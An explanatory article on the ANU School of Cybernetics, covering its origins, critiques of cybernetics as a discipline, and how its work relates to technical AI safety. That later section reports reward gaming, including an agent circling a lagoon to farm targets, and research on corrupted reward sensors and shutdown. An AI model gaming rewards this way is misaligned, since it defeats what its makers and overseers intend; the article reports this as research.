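# Reception and Critiques of the ANU School of Cybernetics

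## What did the Australian National University set out to create?

The School of Cybernetics is a teaching and research school at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. It began in 2017 as the 3A Institute, a small venture that ANU set up with Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The institute's director, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, wanted to create a new branch of engineering to manage artificial intelligence (AI) safely as it spread into everyday machines and institutions. In 2021 ANU turned the institute into a school and named it after cybernetics, a field that dates from the 1940s. Bell later ran the university for twenty months. In 2025 and 2026 there was a public dispute over the school's cost, standards and influence.

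### Cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, living things and societies. The word comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, meaning "steersman". A steersman checks the boat's heading, compares it with the intended course, moves the rudder, and checks again.

GardenBuddy, a student project in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Prototypes for a better future* (2025), monitors the soil in vegetable beds and adds water when it is too dry. Watering changes the next soil reading, which determines whether the system waters again, forming a simple feedback loop. The device also shows the gardener how the bed varies through the day and the season. The gardener may then move the plants or change the settings, which creates a second, slower loop. The school wants its students to argue about questions such as whether the "system" is only the box in the soil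 or also includes the gardener and the garden. It prefers the broader definition, which is what people mean when they credit the school with a systems-level approach.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in the 1940s. Much of the field's early development took place at the Macy conferences, held in New York between 1946 and 1953, which brought together mathematicians, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and anthropologists. Bell, in *Why we need a cybernetic future*, credits Wiener and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson with convening them. In her account, the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College then replaced the term "cybernetics" with "artificial intelligence", and the newer field stopped treating technology, people and ecology as parts of one changing system. Bell wanted to recover that approach, and her essay, written as director of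 the 3A Institute, also makes a case for the institute.

The school prefers to call the things it studies "cyber-physical systems" rather than "AI", which it regards as a catch-all. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The new cybernetics* defines a cyber-physical system as one that senses its surroundings, infers something from the data and then acts on the physical world. Drones and self-driving cars fit this definition easily, and text-only chatbots less well, though some recent student work deals with less physical kinds of AI.

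### The 3A Institute

Brian Schmidt, an astronomer who was then ANU's vice-chancellor (its chief executive), recruited Bell from the chipmaker Intel at the start of 2017. She had joined Intel in 1998, led its first user-experience research laboratory and become a vice president. According to Advance, an organisation that celebrates Australians working overseas, Schmidt called to tell her it was "time to come back". She was the first of five people appointed under a scheme he had created for entrepreneurial fellows. In iTnews' *ANU poaches Intel's Dr Genevieve Bell* (2017), Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, described her brief as combining data science, design thinking and ethnography (the close observation of how people live and work) to find new approaches to engineering.

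The institute opened that September. Bell told The Canberra Times that she meant to "build a new applied science", and the paper reported that she had five years to do it. She said computer science and engineering were two ways to approach the problem, but she thought there was room for another. The founding plan was to produce, by 2022, an intellectual framework, a curriculum that joined theory to practice, and a first generation of certified practitioners with a professional qualification. Data61 was the founding partner and, according to Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan*, contributed staff and resources. The institute was part of ANU's ten-year expansion of engineering and computing. It was also the first of several "innovation institutes", which operated alongside the established research and teaching programs and were free to try new kinds of course.

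### Autonomy, agency and assurance

The three As in the institute's name stand for three groups of questions about an AI system. A self-driving car is a convenient case.

*Autonomy* asks what the machine should do by itself. Getting the car to brake in time is a technical problem, but the ANU School of Cybernetics also wants to know whether the car ought to drive itself at all, and to what degree. It asks, too, how an autonomous system differs from an automated one. (A car wash is automated, since it runs through a fixed sequence. A car that picks its speed from what its sensors report is doing something more open-ended.)

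*Agency* concerns how much the machine may decide without a person. If the car learns from its driving, may it change its own behaviour? Does it then bear any responsibility for what it does? Who can override it? These questions overlap a good deal with the ones about autonomy. Roughly, autonomy is about whether to hand over the task, while agency is about what limits apply to the machine once it has the task.

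*Assurance* is about how everyone else can be confident in the result. A company may design a car in one country and sell it in another with different roads and laws, so somebody has to work out which rules apply and whether they are good enough. When the institute opened, Bell put risk, indemnity, privacy and trust under this heading.

The institute later added three more themes. "Interfaces" covers how people deal with such a system and whether they know they are dealing with AI. "Indicators" covers what to measure besides productivity and efficiency, and how the choice of metric can change what the system does. "Intent" covers why the system exists, whom it serves, and what power its owners have over the people it affects.

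All six themes consist of questions. The school presents them as the beginnings of a critical practice of engineering, and they include no test that a particular car could pass or fail.

### The master's degree

Bell had first planned three years of case studies, followed by teaching. At the beginning of 2018 she decided to put teaching first, because she thought the world would have moved on by 2021 and organisations needed trained people before then. The staff began recruiting students for a degree that did not yet have a curriculum, and described their method as teaching the new branch of engineering into existence.

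Sixteen students started in February 2019, with scholarships supported by Microsoft, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, and the Australian bank Macquarie Group. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020) reports that the sponsors also suggested ideas for students to explore and introduced staff and students to industry. The students learned to frame critical questions about cyber-physical systems, studied examples from industry, and learned enough programming, hardware and networking to build their own system. They finished in early 2020 with a project alongside an industry or research partner. Staff collected video diaries, surveys and workshop notes throughout, and changed the courses as they went. Half of the class wanted to continue to a PhD, which the staff had not predicted.

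Kathy Reid, a member of that first class, built SenseBreast, a prosthetic breast for women recovering from cancer surgery. According to Women's Agenda's *Smart breast set to improve the lives of breast cancer survivors*, sensors in the prosthesis record movement, temperature and pressure, and the data can then shape a physiotherapy program for the wearer. The device illustrates the degree's aims well. It provides no treatment itself, and the patient and her physiotherapist complete the feedback loop by acting on the data, so a designer has to think about them as well as the circuit board.

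Later classes have worked similarly. Students take the course Building Cyber-Physical Systems and show their projects at a public Demo Day, which now falls halfway through the program. The projects in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *2026 Masters Demo Day showcase* (2026) include a flood-warning device that monitors how waterlogged soil is, an installation in which visitors' movements trigger responses from a simulated forest, and an interactive simulation of how AI can disrupt a workplace. Some are early prototypes of useful devices, and others are closer to art or argument. The showcase describes their purposes but gives no measurements of how well they work.

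Katherine Daniell, an engineer and public-policy scholar who joined the project early, explained the reasoning with a food metaphor in *Building a new branch of engineering* (Daniell, 2020). She compared multidisciplinary work to a salad, in which every ingredient stays visible, and interdisciplinary work to a casserole. The institute wanted a cake, a practice that combined anthropology, computer science, law and other disciplines so thoroughly that nobody could separate them again. Daniell acknowledged that the staff were still at the salad or casserole stage and were counting on the students to make the cake. She also wrote that nobody yet knew whether the outcome would be a radical departure or "just another turn of system science".

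### From institute to school

In 2020, as part of its pandemic recovery plan, ANU reorganised its engineering and computing college into schools of Computing, Engineering and Cybernetics. The 3A Institute became the core of the School of Cybernetics in January 2021, with Bell as director. In *Systems thinking, thinking systems, and the potential of empty spaces*, published by ATSE, the Australian academy for technology and engineering, Bell calls the change "a leap of faith and paperwork" and says the school was ANU's first new one in decades.

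The school's backers grew to include Meta, the Department of Defence, the National Library of Australia, the Paul Ramsay Foundation and the Commonwealth Bank. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is cybernetics?* lists them, along with Microsoft and KPMG, among the organisations that have given the school more than $10,000 since January 2021. The Commonwealth Bank and the Department of Defence supported the master's degree in particular. Bell sat on the bank's board from 2019 to 2023.

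The school did not officially launch until November 2022. By then the surrounding college had added "Cybernetics" to its name, and Bell was the college's interim dean. According to How (2022), in *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, she hoped the school would encourage a systems-based approach to policy making, and she argued that the systems worth studying always include the human, the ecological and the technical. On this view, the field was wider than AI, and its method also applied to a nineteenth-century telegraph line or to Aboriginal fish traps.

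Bell became the university's vice-chancellor on 1 January 2024. Daniell took over as the school's director that March for a two-year term and still held the post in September 2026. Bell resigned in September 2025, after a year of conflict over Renew ANU, her program to cut $250 million from annual costs. In a statement that the chancellor circulated to staff and students, she said she planned to take leave and then return to the school as a professor (Bishop, 2025, *Message from the Chancellor*). The school's first two PhD students graduated in January 2026.

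### A change of goal

ANU's description of what it was creating changed over these years. In 2017 it was a new applied science, and by 2019 it was a new branch of engineering, with the master's degree as its first graduate program. A transitional description appears on the Australasian Dance Collective's website, where the school's staff do not yet know what to call their "new type of engineering" and are "looking to cybernetics" as an approach in the meantime. In the settled description, on ANU's research portal, the school aims to establish cybernetics as "an important tool for navigating major societal transformations". ANU's 2026 job advertisement *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Associate Professor* again refers to establishing cybernetics in Australia, this time for "national capability building".

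Some of the old wording remains in the ANU College of Systems and Society's *Establishing a new intellectual agenda*, which describes the school's PhD scholarship as being for study in the "New Branch of Engineering". The school would probably deny that its goal changed. It says the aim was always a safe, sustainable and responsible future, and that the institute's work led it to cybernetics as the way to get there.

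Still, the two wordings commit ANU to different things. Bell's favourite precedent for a new branch of engineering was the railway, where a profession grew up to keep people safe as steam engines spread. By that standard, success means a body of knowledge that other universities teach, a qualification that employers recognise, and practitioners whose work is identifiably different from that of a software engineer or a policy adviser. It would also mean professional standards, which the institute was starting to draft in 2019, according to Bell in *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*. An outsider could check most of this, and the original plan included a date for it.

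Making cybernetics an "important tool" is a less demanding aim than founding a discipline, because cybernetics has existed since the 1940s. The aim is also broader, and it has no deadline. Success would mean that public servants, companies and researchers take up the methods of cybernetics and make better decisions with them, about AI or anything else. Uptake is observable, at least in principle, by looking for departments that changed a policy after working with the school. It is much harder to tell whether decisions improved, since that requires some idea of what those people would have decided otherwise.

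## Is cybernetics a sound basis for a new discipline?

### The argument for studying whole systems

Bell's case for cybernetics starts from the effects of putting AI inside other things. In an interview that the ANU School of Cybernetics republished, she lists lifts, trains, the electrical grid and human bodies. She doubts that computer scientists and electrical engineers can deal with the results on their own, and she wants to study "the whole system".

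Suppose the lifts in an office block use software that learns from past calls where they should wait. Few people call from the fourth floor at night, so the lifts stop waiting there. The cleaners on that floor get tired of waiting and take the stairs, so the software records even fewer calls. The lifts still work and the software's predictions are, if anything, improving, so a computer scientist who checked only their accuracy would be satisfied. An ethnographer on the fourth floor would soon hear that the cleaners take the stairs, but might never learn why the lifts no longer wait there.

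Tuddenham (2026), in *What Cybernetics Actually Is (And Why It Matters Now)*, finds a similar loop in large language models. Developers train a model on human writing, people react to its output, and their reactions feed into the next round of training. He complains that most commentators test the model and almost nobody asks whether the institutions adopting it can cope. Tuddenham has spent nearly twenty years on a project to explain cybernetics to the public, so he is hardly neutral. But he does cite the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s and which is more definite than a plea to look at the big picture. Roughly, a regulator needs as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance. A high school that can only ban or allow chatbots has two responses, which is probably too few if its teachers face cheating, wrong answers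 and students who confide in the software instead of a counsellor.

Cybernetics also has a record of getting people from distant fields to work on the same problem. The Macy conferences did this, as did the Ratio Club, a British dining club of university scientists, hospital doctors and researchers from government laboratories. In *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*, Carrigan (2019) quotes a description of the club by Andrew Pickering, a historian of British cybernetics.

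Ashby was a member, and he built a machine called the homeostat, which Pickering explains in a chapter of Hui's *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024). Each homeostat turned electrical inputs into outputs. Ashby wired several together, treating one as a brain and the others as its surroundings. If the currents settled down, the machines kept their settings. If the currents grew, a switch inside each machine jumped to a new setting at random, and kept jumping until the whole combination was stable.

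Pickering sees the same pattern in how operators now manage the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River. After engineers completed the dam in 1963, sandbanks downstream began to disappear and local species came close to extinction. In 1983 the reservoir nearly overflowed, the engineers released a lot of water, and the flood unexpectedly rebuilt the sandbanks. The operators now stage floods from time to time, watch how the river responds, and adjust the next flood. Staged floods maintain the sandbanks best when they coincide with natural floods on two rivers that join the Colorado below the dam, because the natural floods bring the sediment.

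The dam is good evidence for the method. It is weaker evidence that the method needs its own discipline, since Pickering told Davenport (2021), in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, that people who take cybernetic approaches to the environment don't call them cybernetic.

The homeostat also illustrates a problem with studying everything at once. Ashby showed that the time such machines need to settle grows exponentially as the system gets more complicated. Suppose each unit has an even chance of settling after a reset, all the units have to settle together, and the machine tries one combination a second. Four units would take about sixteen seconds on average, and sixty would take about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Researchers who study an AI system along with its users, owners, laws and surroundings have a similar problem, and they need a good way to decide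 what to leave out. Bell is aware of this, and told Alice Gibb in an interview for the advisory firm Brunswick that leaders should ask where a system's edges are. That's the right question, but the school's preference for drawing the edges widely makes it harder to answer.

### Who has endorsed the approach

Most of the public praise comes from people with a stake in the school. Julie Bishop, ANU's chancellor, cut the ribbon at the 2022 launch and, according to How, summed up cybernetics as "an understanding and transformation of society through technological development", a description that would also fit technology policy or a fair amount of economic history. The General Sir John Monash Foundation calls the school "an engine for innovation" while promoting a podcast with Daniell, who held one of the foundation's scholarships. Camille Morhardt gave Bell an admiring introduction on an Intel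 podcast when Bell was still an Intel vice-president. Gibb's interview is also friendly and describes Bell as an important global voice on AI.

Outside organisations have also worked with the school. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cybernetic Practitioner Network launched* (2022) describes a professional network that the school co-founded with the foundation of the telecommunications company Telstra, the Human Technology Institute and two other groups. This and the sponsors' money suggest that partners find the school worth working with, but they may well have joined for its people or contacts, and would perhaps have done the same if it had a different name. Half of the first class wanted to stay for a PhD after a year there, which shows real confidence in the school. But they had studied on scholarships and knew the staff well, so they too may have had reasons other than cybernetics.

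N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who wrote one of the standard histories of cybernetics, visited the ANU School of Cybernetics in 2025 as the guest of Chris Danta, a professor there. The school's *N. Katherine Hayles visits School of Cybernetics* (2025) calls her a leading voice in twenty-first-century cybernetics but doesn't include her opinion of the school. In her chapter in Hui's book, she says cybernetics is worth saving but needs repairs. Later cyberneticians defined cognition as something only living things do, which left out computers, so she redefines cognition as interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning. Her definition lets her study people, other organisms and computers as parts of one system, which is close to what Bell wants to do.

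Yuk Hui, the philosopher who edited the book, has no obvious tie to ANU. He writes that cybernetics slowly vanished from university curriculums except, "surprisingly", at ANU. He wants it back in education as a remedy for divided disciplines and superficial interdisciplinary work, but warns that applying it to politics tends to produce police states and surveillance. The media theorist Geert Lovink, introducing an interview for the Institute of Network Cultures (2026), mentions Bell's call for a "Cybernetics 2.0" in a single sentence. Neither assesses what the school teaches. Assessments in cybernetics and systems journals are hard to find, which is odd because so few university schools are named after the field.

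### The first attempt at a discipline

Cyberneticians have already tried once to establish their field in universities, and by the 1970s they had mostly failed. Ronald Kline recounts the attempt in *The Cybernetics Moment*. According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, including a worldview, a buzzword and a theory of automation. Between 1943 and 1970, cyberneticians claimed to varying degrees that they were producing a new universal science. In *How to Be Universal*, Bowker (1993) analysed the rhetoric they used to support this claim.

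Anna-Verena Nosthoff, the scholar whom Lovink interviewed, adds that by the time Margaret Mead called on the field to transform itself, the word "cybernetics" had become so broad that people were unsure what it meant. Nosthoff also criticises the early cyberneticians for describing social, technical and biological systems in the same abstract terms, which hid the differences between them, and for ignoring philosophers who objected. *The human face of cybernetics*, published in *Kybernetes*, one of the field's own journals, is even harsher, concluding that cybernetics "has failed both as a concept and a project".

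Pickering's explanation is more mundane. He told Davenport that the second generation of cyberneticians had no jobs and no obvious sources of funding. In the passage Carrigan quotes, Pickering also argues that the field could neither impose standards on research nor offer newcomers a career. He rather likes the resulting freedom and counts the lack of discipline as both a strength and a weakness.

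None of these writers is judging ANU's school in these passages, so applying their work to it takes some care. If Pickering is right, ANU has supplied much of what early cybernetics lacked, including salaried posts, a degree and a route to a doctorate. If Kline's diagnosis is better, salaries won't help much, and a school that applies its method to AI, telegraph lines and fish traps risks the same problem of being too many things at once.

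Defenders of cybernetics often reply that it didn't fail. Tuddenham argues that control theory, ecology, family therapy and other fields absorbed its ideas and dropped the name. A review of Kline's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) gives this some support, since the reviewer thinks the independent discipline has largely vanished while many of its concepts remain. This is a good defence of the ideas but an awkward one for a new school, because if control engineers and ecologists already use feedback, a separate discipline has to offer them something they don't have.

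Cybernetics has survived as a discipline in some places. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim has had a Department of Engineering Cybernetics under that name since 1972, according to NTNU's *The history of the Department of Engineering Cybernetics*. NTNU's *About the Department* lists 36 academic staff and 110 PhD candidates. The department grew out of control engineering, and its fields include real-time systems and the automation of fisheries.

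The University of Reading in England taught a BSc in cybernetics until the mid-2010s. A review found that most courses in its School of Systems Engineering had too few students to be viable, that the school had lost £1.94 million in a year, and that its research results were disappointing. Reading's *University Executive Board recommends major reorganisation of Systems Engineering* (2015) listed the cybernetics degree among those to close to new students from 2016. But the list also included degrees in robotics and artificial intelligence, so a closure like this is weak evidence about whether a subject has a future.

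### Art, literature and engineering

In July 2026 the journalist Julie Hare, one of the school's most persistent critics, questioned whether ANU's version belongs with these others. The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style* contrasts the highly technical cybernetics practised elsewhere with the school's heavy emphasis on art, literature, and Indigenous culture and knowledge. Hare found that only a "tiny handful" of the academics on the school's website had qualifications in engineering, computer systems or maths, though she accepts that many of them have substantial research careers.

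Reading's old cybernetics degree required A-levels in mathematics and in either physics or electronics. According to the University of Reading's *BSc Cybernetics* (2016), the compulsory courses covered engineering mathematics, signal processing, control systems and neural networks. One small compulsory module in the final year covered social, legal and ethical questions. ANU's master's students learn some programming, hardware and networking, but they spend much more of their time on questions of that sort.

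The school considers its breadth a strength. Its profile on ANU's research portal describes its programs as extending computer science and engineering with design ethnography, philosophy, history and business strategy. Daniell's list of the backgrounds of the institute's early staff and students included theoretical physics, civil engineering, English and journalism. Bell doesn't accept that Indigenous knowledge is a departure from engineering. She told Gibb that the largest technical systems near her were Aboriginal fisheries, which she dated to 20,000 years ago.

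The history of cybernetics partly supports the school. Hare's description of cybernetics elsewhere fits Trondheim and Reading, but not the British cyberneticians whom Pickering studied. One of them, Gordon Pask, built a machine in the 1950s that turned live music into a light show and "got bored" if the musician repeated himself, forcing him to try something new. Pickering thinks such artworks teach people how to deal with systems they can't fully understand. Anthropologists also took part in the Macy conferences on cybernetics from the start.

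A narrower form of the objection still holds. The Reading degree taught students to predict whether a feedback loop would settle or swing out of control. If a garden device that waters dry soil reads its sensor before the water has soaked in, it will keep watering and flood the bed. A control engineer can calculate how long the device should wait. Someone trained to ask whom the device serves, and whether the gardener is part of the system, has learned something valuable but can't do that calculation. A new branch of *engineering* would presumably need people who can do both, and Hare's count of qualifications, though crude, is a reason to doubt that the staff have the right balance of skills.

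Woroni, ANU's student newspaper, reports that academics inside and outside the university question the school's value to ANU's intellectual life. It doesn't name them or give their reasons, so the claim is hard to assess.

### A school for cybernetics and none for sociology

The sociologist Alastair Greig raised a different complaint in *The loss of the school of sociology undermines decades of intellectual investment* (Canberra Times, 2025). A restructure that ANU proposed that year would merge the School of Sociology into a new "School of Social Foundations and Futures". Greig pointed out that "a newly emerging interdisciplinary field like cybernetics" had its own school, while a discipline that regularly ranked in the world's top twenty would lose its school. He feared that sociology would decline, as he said disciplines often do after such mergers.

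Greig's complaint was about priorities, not whether cybernetics is sound, and he had an obvious professional interest in the outcome. A former senior ANU academic, whom Hare quotes without naming, suggests one answer to that complaint. She sees a possible strategic case for cybernetics if its purpose was to attract students from many disciplines and increase master's and research enrolments, which are small in computing.

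Another possible reply is that sociology needs an ANU school less than cybernetics does, because sociology has departments all over the world and would carry on without this one, while ANU's kind of cybernetics might not survive without its school. But anyone who makes this reply concedes a good deal to Greig, because it means ANU was protecting an experiment while cutting something that had already proved itself. That can be a sensible risk for a university, provided it has some way of telling whether the experiment is working.

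### Does the discipline exist yet?

Tom Worthington, a blogger with ties to ANU, was friendly but doubtful after attending the 3A Institute's opening for its first students in February 2019. He wrote in Higher Education Whisperer's *New Applied Science of Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) that inventing a discipline while teaching it is "rarely attempted, and even more rarely succeeds". He suggested that the students research earlier attempts, such as environmental studies at Griffith University in Queensland and the Bauhaus, the German art and design school. Environmental studies was so new in the early 1970s that the first chairman's main challenge was to work out what the field was, but Griffith still teaches it. The Bauhaus suffered from internal conflict and outside pressure, and Worthington found the present institution in its old building much less radical.

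The Bauhaus is a more encouraging precedent than he suggests. It closed in 1933 after fourteen years, but its teachers took its methods to other schools, and design students around the world still learn some of them. By that standard, the School's success depends on whether anyone outside ANU adopts what it has made.

The ANU School of Cybernetics' first two doctorates, announced in January in *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026), are a start towards a new discipline. Lorenn Ruster studied how entrepreneurial organisations can practise responsible AI, and Ned Cooper studied how people participate in machine-learning research and development. Both topics suit the school's aims, but either could have come from a department of human-computer interaction or management. They are also the first cybernetics PhDs only in ANU's sense of the word. NTNU's *Doctoral degrees completed at the Department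 of Engineering Cybernetics (1961-1998)* includes earlier theses on compressors and on keeping an underwater vehicle in position.

Ruster and Cooper both took the school's master's degree before their doctorates, as the school normally requires. According to the course listing on Top Universities, PhD applicants must have completed the ANU Master of Applied Cybernetics with a grade-point average of at least 6. The school considers exemptions for people with equivalent experience only on its director's advice. The rule is sensible because it gives doctoral students the same grounding, and early cybernetics had no comparable way to train newcomers. It also means that the school mostly examines people it has already taught. A physicist, by contrast, can usually start a doctorate at a university where she has never studied, because physicists agree on what she should know.

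That kind of agreement is hard to find in cybernetics. The school has its themes and their questions, and at the launch Bell listed feedback loops and circular causality among its modelling tools. She also admitted to How that practitioners need to do better on metrics. The wider field can't offer much of a ready-made syllabus. In 2009 Tuddenham's organisation asked members of the American Society for Cybernetics what an educated person should understand about their subject. Ten senior members replied, but their answers stayed in a scanned document until 2026, when Tuddenham sorted them into seven principles. Cybernetics does have its own journals, but they are much older than the school and are not ANU's achievement.

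The case for cybernetics as a new discipline is weakest on uptake by other universities. Woroni notes that the school boasts of the world's only Master of Applied Cybernetics, and the Monash foundation praises the program as the "first and only" one of its kind. Being the only one was a fair source of pride in 2019, but seven years later it means that no other university has copied the degree.

Reading's graduates could eventually apply for the status of Chartered Engineer, which employers recognise. ANU's practitioner network was meant to help people develop new skills and a shared language, but a network is not a qualification that employers ask for. Cooper has gone to Cornell University to work on human-AI interaction and AI governance, fields that had their own conferences and job titles before the school existed.

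## How does the school's work relate to technical AI safety?

ANU founded the 3A Institute to help people manage AI safely. Technical AI safety researchers would describe their aim in nearly the same words, but they mostly mean something else by "safe".

### Two meanings of "safe AI"

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who supposedly owed it money. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported, so anyone with irregular work could appear to be in debt. The software worked as its makers intended, and the government used it to raise unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

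An AI system that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game failed in the opposite way. Nobody got hurt, but the system didn't do what its makers intended. The researchers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course and assumed it would also finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there.

Technical AI safety researchers mostly study whether a model does what its makers intend, which they call alignment, and how to detect when it doesn't. The school, whose phrase is "safe, sustainable and responsible", is more interested in failures like Robodebt. Alignment in this sense would not have prevented Robodebt, because a model that did what its makers intended would still have sent the letters.

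### Teaching and advice

The school teaches people about large language models with paper and dice. Participants count which word follows which in a children's book, then roll dice to generate new text, so that common pairs come up more often. The school's *LLMs Unplugged* also describes a series of hardbound books containing these counts for whole novels. In the *Frankenstein* volume, "abandoned" can be followed by a comma, "his" or "me". Each has a three in ten chance, and a ten is rerolled. An edition that uses the previous two words instead of one gives more coherent text but is much thicker.

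More than 400 people have done these activities, from primary-school pupils to senior public servants. In one session the poet Matt Heffernan brought a poem in English and in Luritja, an Aboriginal language, and participants built models from it. Models built from the Luritja text produced Luritja, which illustrates how much a model depends on its training data.

The school tells participants that their grid paper differs from GPT-4 in "scale, not sorcery", and its workshop page says the "black box" of AI is really basic logic with some probability mixed in. These larger claims are harder to accept, because counting doesn't scale up that way. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, nearly all of which appear in no book, so a counting model usually has no entry for a new sentence. Training a neural network instead adjusts billions of numbers until it can handle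 unfamiliar text, and nobody writes the rules it ends up with. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. The dice exercise covers neither of these steps, which alignment researchers worry about a great deal.

Evidence that the workshops work is still limited. In the ANU School of Cybernetics' *The computer-free guide to computer science and large language models* (2026), the facilitator Cole Cooney reports that participants become more confident. Ben Swift, who created the project, is advertising for a PhD student to evaluate how well it builds AI literacy.

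The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) lists other work of this kind, including an essay by Chris Danta, a talk by Kathy Reid for technical experts, and media commentary on AI companions and AI therapy. The school also reports being invited to a parliamentary inquiry into generative AI in education.

The same review of 2025 highlights Angie Abdilla, a professor at the school who works on Indigenous protocols for AI. It says her contribution to the first International AI Safety Report involved "collaborating with over 100 writers from 30 countries", which makes her sound like a co-writer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey by 96 experts of the evidence on general-purpose AI, instead thanks her for support, comments and feedback. Both that report and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* list Old Ways New, the organisation she founded and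 directs, among their civil society reviewers, but neither lists the school as a reviewer. Reviewing is useful, and an expert on Indigenous knowledge may well have noticed things that others missed, but reviewing isn't research on models.

The school's staff train some models, including the tiny dice models, and Swift lists AI model development among his methods. Gabriela Ferraro works on applied machine learning and language technology, and Sungyeon Hong uses mathematical tools to study how meaning changes when people communicate through AI. But the school describes the interests of 17 potential PhD supervisors, none of whom mentions alignment or interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network).

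### A paper on OpenAI's safety policy

The school comes closest to technical AI safety in a paper about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will check its models for dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update counted at least 12 companies with such a framework in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. Two of the paper's six authors, Katherine Daniell and Lorenn Ruster, were at the school. A later version of the paper with a seventh author, *Affordance Analyses of AI Safety Policies*, appeared in June 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to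 the school's page on ANU's research portal.

An affordance is, roughly, what an object makes it possible or easy for someone to do. The method grades affordances by strength. A sign that asks passengers to pay is a "request", while a full-height turnstile is a "demand", because nobody gets through without a ticket. An object can also encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. The researchers applied this method to OpenAI's document for each of the three parties with power over its decisions: the chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks the document covers with 24 categories from a catalogue of AI risks maintained at MIT.

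They found that the framework prioritized evaluating three of the 24 categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The framework requested evaluations but did not require any, and it allowed the chief executive to act without the advisory group. They also concluded that it encouraged OpenAI to release models with a "medium" capability for severe harm.

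The point about the chief executive rests on OpenAI's own wording, though the board can reverse his decisions under the same document. The claim about encouragement is weaker, because OpenAI had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" on the grounds that they made no practical difference to its work. That looks more like allowing such releases than encouraging them. The researchers also stress that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the method partly guarantees the main result.

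The preprint also contains an error that matters to its argument. It cites a May 2024 announcement to say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was co-leading the board's safety committee, but Altman left the committee in September 2024, a year before the preprint came out.

People in the AI safety community reached a similar verdict for different reasons. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, praises the document for covering misaligned models inside the company, but finds its safeguards against them inadequate and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to OpenAI leaving out persuasion risks. These critics ask whether the tests and safeguards would work, while Coggins and colleagues ask who could ignore them, and a regulator would want to know both. Their paper contributes to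 AI governance, but the researchers studied a document and ran no experiments on a model.

### Alignment research elsewhere at ANU

When the 3A Institute opened in 2017, ANU already had a group working on technical AI safety. Its leader, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, was known for AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove results about it, including how such an agent might go wrong.

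In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, Hutter's student Tom Everitt classified the ways an agent that learns from rewards could end up with the wrong goal, and proposed design changes to address each one. In an earlier paper with Hutter and three DeepMind researchers, he studied agents whose reward sensor is sometimes wrong. Suppose 20 good situations give high readings, and one bad situation does too because its sensor is stuck at the maximum. An agent that always seeks the highest reading will settle in the bad situation, but one that picks at random among all 21 will end up there only about 5% of the time.

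Most of this work is no longer done in Canberra. Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, the year the first master's students arrived at the 3A Institute, and Everitt also moved to DeepMind. Jan Leike, another of Hutter's doctoral students, later led alignment work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. ANU was losing much of its strength in technical AI safety just as it built up the school's newer approach to safe AI. The school didn't displace Hutter's group, and nothing suggests that the two competed for money.

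Seth Lazar, a philosopher who led a large ANU project on machine intelligence and ethics, worked somewhere between the school's approach and technical AI safety. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked on whose terms AI should be safe, and argued that technical fixes alone would not be enough. Bell could have made the same argument, but Lazar also took part directly in the alignment debate. He has contributed to the school's work at least once, since Coggins and colleagues thank him for his help with their paper.

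### Wiener's warning

An early statement of the alignment problem came from cybernetics. In a 1960 article in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", Norbert Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Alignment researchers still quote this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses it to introduce the alignment problem in his book *Human Compatible*.

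People often overlook that Wiener's warning about getting the purpose right applies to machines that nobody can correct in time. In cybernetic terms, the feedback loop through the human operator is too slow. Researchers can therefore work on both the purpose and the ability to interrupt the machine. Everitt's thesis covers both, including when a powerful system would let people shut it down. At ANU, Hutter's group probably did the most with Wiener's warning, but its members didn't call their work cybernetics.

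The school asks about purpose and interruption under its themes of "intent" and "agency". Wiener would presumably also have asked how to build a machine that has the right purpose and lets people interrupt it, but the school has published little on that. Its descriptions of PhD supervisors mention Wiener once, for a glove meant to help deaf people feel speech. Staff descriptions are poor evidence of what people read, though, and some of the supervisors surely know his 1960 article.

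### An illustration: a chatbot and a deluded user

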